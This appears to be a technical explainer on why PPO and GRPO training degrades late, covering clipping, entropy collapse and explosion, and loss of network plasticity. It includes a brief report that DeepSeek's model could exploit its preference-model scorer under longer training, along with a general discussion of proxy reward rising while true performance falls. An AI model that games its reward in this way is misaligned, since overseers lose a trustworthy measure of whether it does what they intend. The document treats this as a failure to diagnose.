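# Why policy optimization gets worse late in training, and what choosing checkpoints by score selects for

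## What is policy optimization, and what counts as a late collapse?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Policy optimization methods directly change the program's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, usually by adjusting a neural network in many small steps. Engineers use these methods to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. One of the most widely used is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017.

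In training runs with PPO and related algorithms, performance often climbs, peaks and then gets worse, sometimes slightly and sometimes until little of the learned skill remains. Practitioners therefore save copies of the network during training and keep the one that scores best. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have studied the causes of these declines, and ways to reduce them, much more than the choice of which copy to report.

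### A walking robot and a maths problem

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares versions of PPO on seven robotics tasks. One of them, Walker2d, uses a simulated two-legged robot. The state at each instant consists of the robot's joint angles, posture and speed. An action is a set of torques applied to the joints. The reward is mostly forward speed, with a small bonus for staying upright and a small deduction for effort. An episode runs from a starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out.

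The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For the walker it is a small neural network that outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the program draws the actual torques from those curves. The return is the total reward collected in one episode. Many papers weight later rewards a little less, which gives

$$G = \sum_{i} \gamma^{i}\, r(s_i, a_i),$$

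where $r(s_i,a_i)$ is the reward for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula is a plain sum.

One policy produces different returns because the starting pose varies and the actions are partly random. The policy's true return, its average over all the episodes it could produce, is the measure that matters. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a task like Walker2d, so researchers estimate it. Echevarrieta and colleagues fixed 500 starting states for each task and ran every policy from all of them, a far larger sample than most experimenters use.

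A language model that answers maths problems fits the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned reward when the final answer was correct, plus some for using the required format. In 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

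### Collect, estimate, update

PPO repeats three stages. First, the program runs the current policy for a while and records every state, action and reward. Next, it estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than usual. Then it adjusts the policy to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, discards the data and starts again. Under the default settings on the *Proximal Policy Optimization* page of OpenAI's Spinning Up teaching material, each round collects 4,000 steps of experience and makes up to 80 adjustments to the policy.

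The middle stage needs a standard of comparison, because a robot already walking at good speed will collect plenty of reward whatever it does next. A high return from that point is weak evidence that the particular torque it applied was a good choice. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future return from each state. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that situation. In the simplest estimate, if the critic predicts 2,000 further points and the robot goes on to collect 2,150, the advantage is +150.

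That estimate is noisy, since everything that happens later in the episode feeds into it. Most implementations blend it with shorter-range comparisons of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V$ is the critic's prediction. The term $\delta_t$ compares the critic's prediction before the action with the reward received plus its prediction afterwards. Adding up these terms, with shrinking weights for later steps, gives a steadier advantage estimate, at the price of relying more on the critic.

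A language model's critic is typically another network about the size of the policy, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the last. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

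### The clipped objective

Collecting data is expensive, so it is tempting to make many adjustments on each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this without a brake often produced destructively large changes to the policy. Their remedy was to maximize the following quantity, in the version of the method known as PPO-Clip:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

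$\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, which training adjusts, and $\theta_{old}$ for the weights that produced the batch. The subscript $t$ marks one recorded step, with state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that action in that state. The ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1, because $\theta$ starts equal to $\theta_{old}$, and measures how far the action's probability has moved since the batch was collected (for continuous actions such as torques, it compares probability densities). $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the clip range, commonly 0.2. The min takes the smaller of the two products, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ averages over the batch.

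Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.5, and the token's advantage is +1. At the start the ratio is 1 and the term is worth 1. Raising the probability to 0.6 brings both the ratio and the term to 1.2. Raising it to 0.7 brings the ratio to 1.4, but the clipped product stays at 1.2, and the term is the smaller of the two products, so there is no incentive to go past 0.6. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.4. The minimum also matters when an update moves the probability the wrong way. If the probability of the token with advantage +1 has fallen to 0.35, the unclipped product is the smaller one, so the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) still raises the probability.

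Clipping made a large difference on the seven robot tasks that Schulman and colleagues tested. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with a clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the same method averaged −0.39, dragged down by one task on which it finished far worse than the random policy it had started from.

Clipping is still weaker than its name implies. Once the token's probability has passed 0.6, the gradient on that sample is zero, so nothing in the objective pulls the probability back. Liu (2026) explains in *The Clipping Function in PPO* that, for a fixed positive advantage, every ratio from $1+\epsilon$ upwards maximizes the term equally well.

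And the ratio can keep moving, because all the samples share one set of weights. An adjustment made for the sake of other samples in the batch also shifts the probability of this one. On almost all of their benchmark tasks, Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, measured ratios above 4, against a nominal limit of 1.2. Implementations therefore add further safeguards. OpenAI's version measures the average KL divergence between the new and old policies, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, and stops adjusting for that round once it passes a threshold. (Clipping also becomes less reliable when the policy network's internal features collapse, as Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found in *No Representation, No Trust*.)

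Two more terms recur in any account of decline. The entropy of a policy measures how spread out its choices are. In a state $s$ it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

summed over the possible actions. With two equally likely actions it is 0.69; at 99% against 1% it is 0.06. OpenAI describes the usual course of PPO training as a gradual loss of randomness, and some implementations add a bonus for entropy to slow that loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights from one moment of training. Spinning Up saves one every ten rounds by default, critic included.

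### Why the next policy can be worse

In policy optimization, the policy generates its own training data, so the data changes as the policy changes. The usual reason to expect steady progress is that the dataset is fixed, as it is in ordinary supervised learning, and that reason doesn't apply here.

The batch contains only states that the old policy visited, and its advantages measure how good each action was, assuming the old policy carried on afterwards. If an update makes the robot lean further forward, it reaches poses that the batch hardly covers. The batch is also a small sample, so some bad actions look good by luck. An error can also carry over into later batches. If an update makes the robot trip on its third step, the next batch consists mostly of tripping, and the program has to relearn walking from data that contain almost no walking. Wang and colleagues give this dependence of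 the data on the policy as the reason a badly sized step can cause severe degradation.

There is a theorem that guarantees improvement, and its terms explain why it gives little protection in practice. It belongs to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method that PPO simplified. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the true performance of a new policy and $L(\pi)$ for the performance that the old policy's data predict for it. In the form Wang and colleagues give,

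$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{old}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|.$$

If the right-hand side increases, so does true performance. But with the common discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the penalty far exceeds the predicted gain for all but very small policy changes. The theorem also assumes exact advantages. To learn at a useful speed, TRPO and PPO use estimated advantages and take larger steps than the theorem covers.

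### Five curves

A downward stretch in a training curve is normal, and whether it counts as a late collapse depends on its cause. A late collapse is a lasting fall in true performance after a peak. In practice, people confuse at least five patterns.

| Pattern | Training reward | True performance | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy dip | Falls briefly | Unchanged, or soon back at its old level | The same checkpoint again on fresh episodes, then later checkpoints |
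| Plateau | Flat | Flat | Averages over long stretches of training |
| Slow decline | Drifts down | Drifts down and stays down | The same averages, compared with the peak |
| Sudden collapse | Drops steeply | Drops steeply and stays down | Entropy, gradient size and KL divergence around the drop |
| Rising reward, falling performance | Keeps rising | Falls | A test that played no part in the reward |

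Dips caused by evaluation noise are the most common false alarms. Suppose the walker's return varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1,000 points. An average over 10 episodes then has a standard error of about 316 points, and two evaluations of the same weights will often differ by several hundred. With 500 episodes, the standard error falls to about 45. Running every checkpoint from the same starting states, as Echevarrieta and colleagues did, further reduces the noise in the comparison. If the later checkpoint still scores lower, the policy really did get worse, and only subsequent checkpoints can show whether it recovers.

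How long to wait is a matter of convention. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, offer one of the few explicit rules. They used GRPO to train a small language model on maths problems, with a bonus for short correct answers. They counted a run as collapsed when accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps and the average length of the reasoning fell below a threshold. The length condition suits the failure they were studying, in which answers become too short to reason in; the rest of the rule would carry over to other tasks. Two of their runs used the same reward and differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, went as follows:

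| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable run | 86.2% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 84.4% |
| Collapsed run | 87.8% | 87.8% | 80.6% | 67.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |

Up to step 400, the accuracy figures do not show which run is about to fail. Answer length gives an earlier hint, since by then the failing run's average answer had shrunk to 2,778 tokens, against 4,678 in the stable run. The stable run ends 4.2 points below its best accuracy. If each score rests on one answer per problem, the standard error of that difference is roughly 2 points, so the drop could be noise or the start of a slow decline. Training stopped there, so there are no later scores to show which it was.

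No agreed rate separates a slow decline from a sudden collapse. The failing run lost 32 points in 600 steps, which looks gradual if the model is tested every 200 steps and sudden if it is tested every 600. The distinction is still useful because a steep drop suggests looking for a specific event that triggered it. In one experiment in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a single spike in the learning rate, which scales each update, permanently ruined PPO's performance on a simulated running robot. SAC and TD3, two other algorithms that had been earning comparable returns, kept learning through the same disturbance. For language models, *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that entropy and gradients surged as the gap widened between the probabilities computed during text generation and those computed during training, and that reward then declined.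 These signals can be examined afterwards only if they were logged during training.

Echevarrieta and colleagues measure degradation in a way that allows comparison across tasks. They divide the drop from the best return so far to the current return by the drop from the best return to the run's average so far, or to the current return if that is lower. With a best return of 4,000, a current return of 3,000 and an average of 2,500, degradation is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. Degradation is 0 when the run is at its peak and 1 when the current return is at or below the average, so the measure does not distinguish a fall to the average from a fall far below it.

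During a plateau, that number should stay near zero for a long stretch. The policy may still be able to improve, since the set-up may be limiting it. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at about step 8,200, when its trainers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

The last pattern in the table doesn't appear in the training curve. It occurs when the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the trainers want. In the later training stages of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek scored general conversation with neural networks trained to predict human preferences, and found that training on these scores for more steps could lead the model to exploit the scorer. It used those rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Even when the reward is the task itself, as with the walker, the training curve can be slow to show a fall, because it often plots an average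 over recent episodes (Schulman and colleagues used the last 100), some of which may come from earlier, better policies.

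## Does training fail because the policy becomes too certain or too random?

Training can fail either way. In most runs with standard settings, the policy's entropy falls, sometimes almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In other runs, entropy rises until the policy's choices are close to random, which is called entropy explosion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports both in a single project, which trained successive versions of a language model to use a search engine. In version 1, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the model stopped exploring, but in later versions entropy exploded. Some reports call both failures entropy collapse, and "collapse" alone can mean falling entropy or falling reward.

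### How reward concentrates the policy

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Training moves the logits. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the expected change under the simplest policy-gradient method, treating the logits in each state as separate adjustable numbers:

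$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. The probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ appears because the policy samples likely tokens more often, so training adjusts them more often.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two lead to a correct answer, worth 1, and the third leads to a wrong one, worth 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, and the probabilities become 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088. The second token has become less likely, although it is as good as the first, and entropy has dropped from 0.90 to 0.87. In the next batch, the first token is sampled more often, so it receives more of the adjustments and its probability rises further.

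Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write the race between two outcomes $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, training makes the likelier one even more likely relative to the other. One paper concludes that collapse is inherent in the goal of maximizing expected return, and that entropy bonuses only delay it. The claim about bonuses is too strong, because a permanent bonus changes the goal, and in the paper's own simplified setting the best policy for the new goal gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probability.

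Sampling noise also lowers entropy on average. If a policy picks between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and an update moves it at random to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6, the average probabilities stay the same, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 either way. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that expected entropy falls when the updates average to zero and entropy is concave along each of them. In their experiments, standard ways of estimating advantages, which reduce this noise, also slowed the loss of entropy.

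Individual updates can go either way. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive the direction from the advantage and from how likely the token already was:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The policy mostly samples likely tokens, so the effects in the left-hand column dominate, and positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by leaving out some tokens when training a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they left out tokens with negative advantages and at 0.88 when they left out tokens with positive advantages. Cui and colleagues compared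 the upward and downward pressure on entropy during a GRPO run and found that the downward pressure was stronger throughout, especially on easy questions.

### Clipping favours tokens that are already likely

PPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which limits increases much more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with the standard clip range of 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.01, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.012. If it starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, so the clip never takes effect because a probability can't exceed 1. In the DAPO runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

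DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clip range to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. For a rare token with probability 0.01, this raises the limit only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds over rounds. If the token's probability rose by the maximum every round, it would take 22 rounds to reach 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Jin and colleagues confirmed that clipping matters and found that the number of updates per batch and the variety of the training data also matter. The table shows some of their results for the same maths model. Average accuracy covers 64 attempts at each problem in five maths tests, and the last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in those attempts.

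| Training variant | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clip range 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clip range 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Widening the lower clipping range lets training push the probabilities of unlikely, penalized tokens closer to zero (the bottom right cell of the earlier table). With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under default clipping and rose faster under Clip-Higher. When training sets were the same size, the less varied set usually left the model with lower entropy.

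### The entropy–reward law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths or coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy dropped towards zero in every run, and early. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the performance gained. A simple curve fitted the relation between test performance $R$ and entropy $H$:

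$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ must be fitted for each model and dataset. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, the formula gives 34% accuracy at entropy 0.6, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero. That last value, $b - a$, is a ceiling, because the policy cannot improve once its entropy reaches zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve, so Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the model and its data.

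The law describes a plateau well but a late collapse poorly. Performance on this curve is highest at zero entropy, so a policy with no entropy left should stay at its best score indefinitely. A lasting fall after the peak needs some further cause.

It is also doubtful that the model buys accuracy with entropy in any strict sense. Huang and colleagues split a policy's entropy over whole answers into parts. With accuracy $\rho$, and with $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the entropy among correct and incorrect answers,

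$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho)H^-,$$

where $h(\rho)$, the entropy of being right or wrong, is never more than 0.69. Wrong answers vary much more than right ones; in their experiments $H^-$ was usually several times $H^+$. Suppose the values are 80 and 20. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, total entropy falls from about 63 to 45, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Some of the measured fall is therefore just what a more accurate model looks like.

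Jin and colleagues also produced a direct counterexample, using an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy then stayed near that level while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, reaching 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for standard GRPO. Cui and colleagues themselves say that the law may not be universal, since studies with other models or data found different entropy patterns.

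Low entropy can still leave training with too little signal. If a model writes practically the same answer 16 times, all 16 earn the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Chen and colleagues cite a general result that, when a policy chooses from a list of tokens and is trained without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy.

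In one case accuracy fell instead of levelling off, though it fell early in the GRPO run and from a low starting point. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models that were trained on example answers for different lengths of time before GRPO. Longer training on the examples left a model with lower entropy, and the entropy gap between models with 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the examples grew from 4.3-fold at GRPO step 10 to 12.3-fold at step 400. With eight attempts per question, a model that succeeds 8.3% of the time gets no correct answer on half its questions, and so no training signal from them. The Qwen model with the most passes over the examples started above that rate and soon fell below it. The DeepSeek models started at 35% or more and stayed well above it.

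### Robots and the shrinking standard deviation

For a simulated robot, too much certainty has the opposite effect on the gradient. The walker's policy outputs the centre $\mu$ of a bell curve for each torque, and the curve's standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how much the robot explores. Training usually adjusts $\sigma$ too, and $\sigma$ tends to shrink.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out what follows. The log-probability of an action $a$ changes with the centre at the rate

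$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

A typical action lies about one $\sigma$ from the centre, so the gradient is about $\sigma/\sigma^2$, or $1/\sigma$. The curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, grows as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, gradients become 10 times larger and curvature 100 times larger. Gradient methods overshoot when the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that was safe early in training can become far too large.

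The same shift in the policy's centre also changes behaviour more when $\sigma$ is smaller. Shifting the centre by 0.1 produces a KL divergence between the old and new policies of 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 1, and 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Adam, the optimizer that most implementations use, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which offsets much of the growth in gradients but does not reduce the curvature.

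The theorems cover PPO with the same $\sigma$ for every action dimension. They assume that samples are independent, that several quantities have finite averages, and that $\sigma$ changes little within an update. The growth rates also require that the network's output stays sensitive to its weights. Grieco and colleagues estimated the constants behind the gradient result during training and found that they stayed within bounds. They had no efficient way to estimate the constants for curvature, so that result relies more on experiments.

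One experiment tested the growth rates by training a simulated robot arm to reach targets and resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Across 30 random seeds, the gradient grew with an exponent slightly above 1 and the curvature with an exponent of about 2. Because a reset changes $\sigma$ abruptly and leaves almost everything else unchanged, this is fairly direct evidence that $\sigma$ is responsible for the growth.

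A second set of experiments tested whether a shrinking $\sigma$ also causes collapse. They used Slippery Ant, a four-legged simulated robot whose floor changes friction every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed after about 4 million steps, and so did $\sigma$. The researchers then let $\sigma$ shrink as before but cut the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This prevented the collapse, but reward stalled a little above 2,000, while healthier methods reached about 4,000. Finally, they left the learning rate unchanged and made $\sigma$ follow the values recorded in a run with weight regularization, which had not collapsed. Standard PPO then did about as well as that run. Oversized steps therefore account for the collapse, and too little exploration probably accounts for the low plateau. However, the floor in this task keeps changing, and a robot on a constant floor might do well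 enough with a small $\sigma$.

Resetting $\sigma$ also helped a robot arm adapt to a locked joint. On a real arm, with 50 targets per method, the policy retrained after a reset had an average score of 0.045. Policies without the reset averaged between −0.013 and −0.009, whether or not they had an entropy bonus. Each average comes from a single trained policy.

### When the policy becomes too random

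A small rise in randomness can ruin a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of derailing the reasoning, about 37% of answers avoid this. If the chance per token rises to 0.5%, fewer than 1% do. Reward can therefore drop steeply while the average token still looks reasonable.

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied this failure in two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, on maths problems and on questions that require searching tables and text. They counted a run as collapsed when reward halved within 50 gradient steps and stayed down for at least 10. Reward collapsed between steps 160 and 600 in all four pairings of model and dataset they tested, and entropy rose sharply at the same time.

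They used each token's probability and advantage to estimate how much its update would change entropy, then added up the estimates over training. Before the collapse, the running total tracked measured entropy, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95 and Pearson correlations between 0.52 and 0.94. These correlations show that the estimate follows entropy, but not whether entropy drives reward.

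In the token-suppression tests, all four pairings stayed stable for the length of the experiment when updates with a large predicted increase in entropy were discarded. When updates with a large predicted decrease were discarded as well, all four collapsed sooner than with no filter. For Gemma3 on MATH-500, the unfiltered run failed at about step 500, the run that discarded only the large increases survived, and the run that discarded both failed at about step 250. Training on fewer tokens can't explain the benefit, because the run that discarded the most tokens did worst.

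But the researchers chose settings that make collapse likely. Their upper clip range was 9.0, which lets a token's probability rise tenfold before clipping takes effect, and they made four updates per batch. The tests therefore show that rising entropy can make a weakly restrained run collapse, but not how often this happens in ordinary runs. Even with the filter, the Qwen3 model on the search task collapsed at about step 700 when the threshold was looser.

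Entropy can also grow because of how GRPO averages its objective, as the DAPO paper reports. GRPO averages first over the tokens within each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely penalized, and both entropy and length grew. Weighting all tokens equally curbed the growth.

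In tasks with many steps, entropy can rise late in training. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports training small Llama and Qwen models to do household tasks in a text game, shop on a simulated website and search for information. In the household game, entropy stayed fairly low at first and climbed after reward levelled off. On the shopping task, the Llama model's reward dropped abruptly after entropy spiked.

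### Cause or symptom?

In those agent runs, entropy rose after the plateau began, so the rise can't have caused the plateau, though it may have caused the drop that followed. But something else may have caused both the rise and the drop, so experiments that change entropy and leave the rest of the training alone are better evidence than timing.

Such experiments suggest that entropy plays a modest role when language models become too certain. Jin and colleagues trained the same maths model in 19 ways. Its final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, but its average accuracy on the maths tests ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%. The second-best result, 45.5%, came from a model with entropy of 0.017, which anyone judging by entropy alone would have rejected. Over the course of training, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was +0.42 on AIME 2024, +0.09 on MATH-500 and −0.89 on a coding test.

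The low-entropy models did tend to lose variety. The two lowest scores for solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, both just under 68%, came from models with entropy below 0.02, whereas several models with entropy above 0.2 scored about 74% or more. This loss is not a late collapse, but it matters if the model will get many attempts at a problem or if training will continue.

The evidence that entropy plays a causal role is stronger in continuous control, where changing $\sigma$ alone produced or prevented the failure on Slippery Ant. It is also fairly strong for entropy explosion, because suppressing the updates that raise entropy kept the runs from failing. Even there, entropy may only be an intermediate cause. Dead features in the network can make a policy nearly random, and so can a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. In such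 cases, holding entropy down does not fix the underlying problem.

### Entropy bonuses and higher clip limits

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the bonus's strength. In a language model, it rewards spreading probability over any tokens, even though nearly the whole vocabulary is wrong at most points in an answer. Jin and colleagues note that a large coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls a fixed coefficient "notoriously brittle", and Cui and colleagues found simple bonuses ineffective.

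Adaptive bonuses, which switch on only when entropy falls below a target, control entropy much better, but someone has to choose the target, and the choice affects accuracy. In tests by Jin and colleagues, average accuracy was 43.1% with a target of 0.2 and 45.4% with a target of 0.37, compared with 45.0% for standard GRPO.

Clip-Higher reliably prevents entropy collapse, but its effect on performance is less consistent. When the DAPO team added it, their AIME 2024 score rose from 36 to 38, a small part of the rise from 30 to 50 that all their changes produced together. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports that Clip-Higher raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average from 45.8% to 47.2%, while Jin and colleagues saw a one-point loss.

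Clip-Higher can also raise entropy too far, since it doesn't aim for any particular level. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) shows a Qwen3-8B run in which Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later. Between steps 80 and 200, the model's varied vocabulary gave way to rigid templates built on words such as "so" and "let", so the extra entropy wasn't producing more ideas. A modest increase in the upper clipping limit seems a reasonable default, provided someone watches the entropy curve for a rise as well as a fall.

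Cui and colleagues restrain only the few tokens whose updates lower entropy most. Their better method, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to those tokens' probabilities and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average to 52.2%. Their methods gained only about 2 points at 7 billion parameters. When Jin and colleagues tried KL-Cov on their own 7-billion-parameter model, the model scored 43.5%, lower than with standard GRPO.

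## Does the network lose its ability to learn?

In many long runs, the network loses plasticity, which is its ability to fit new targets. This loss alone would only cause a plateau, because a network that has stopped learning should keep performing as well as before. For a late collapse, something else has to damage the policy, and plasticity loss can then prevent the network from recovering. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) likewise attribute the drop in PPO's performance to forgetting a good policy, and the failure to relearn one to plasticity loss.

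### Measuring plasticity

The most direct test is to give a checkpoint a new task, train it for a fixed number of steps and see how much error remains. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, compare that error with the error a new network reaches after the same training. In simplified form,

$$\text{plasticity loss} = c\big(O(\theta_T)\big) - c\big(O(\theta_{init})\big),$$

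where $\theta_T$ stands for the checkpoint's weights, $\theta_{init}$ for new random weights, $O$ for the fixed amount of training and $c$ for the error afterwards. If the checkpoint ends with an error of 0.30 and the new network with 0.10, the plasticity loss is 0.20.

For the new task, Moalla and colleagues train the checkpoint to reproduce the outputs of a second network with random weights, which they record while that network plays. The error that remains after training is the checkpoint's capacity loss. Because the targets have nothing to do with the game, this error measures the checkpoint's ability to learn rather than its skill.

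Checkpoints are hard to compare partly because some start further from the targets than others. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) set each target to the network's current output plus a random offset, so that every checkpoint starts with about the same error. They then report the fraction of that error that training removes.

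These tests take extra training, so most researchers also track cheaper indicators. One is feature rank. A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, and recording them for many states gives a matrix with one row per state and one column per unit. If $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of that matrix, which measure how much it varies along each independent direction, Moalla and colleagues define the rank as

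$$\min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{j \le k} s_j^2}{\sum_{j} s_j^2} > 0.99\Big\}.$$

If the squared values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the rank is 3. Dohare and colleagues sum the values without squaring them, which would give a rank of 4, so ranks from different papers are not comparable. When the rank is very low, the network represents different states by nearly the same features and has trouble choosing different actions in them.

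Another indicator is the share of dead units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is dead if it outputs zero in every recorded state. No gradient flows through it in those states, so training on them can't revive it. Researchers also track the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Large weights tend to go with sharper curvature and unstable gradients.

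### Why one unchanging task is enough

The policy generates its own training data, so the network's inputs keep changing even in a game with fixed rules. As returns rise, the critic's targets change too. An action that was better than average for a weak policy may be worse than average for a strong one. PPO also makes several passes over each batch before discarding it, which fits the network closely to data it will soon stop using.

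Each batch is therefore a slightly different task, and the network starts on it with weights adapted to earlier tasks. Dohare and colleagues argue that the original random weights had useful properties, such as being small and making the units varied, and that training gradually removes these properties.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) trained an agent on one Atari game for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. It then turned the saved policies into a sequence of prediction tasks, in which a network had to estimate the returns each policy would earn. The network lost plasticity over the sequence, even though the tasks were closely related and practice on them might have been expected to help.

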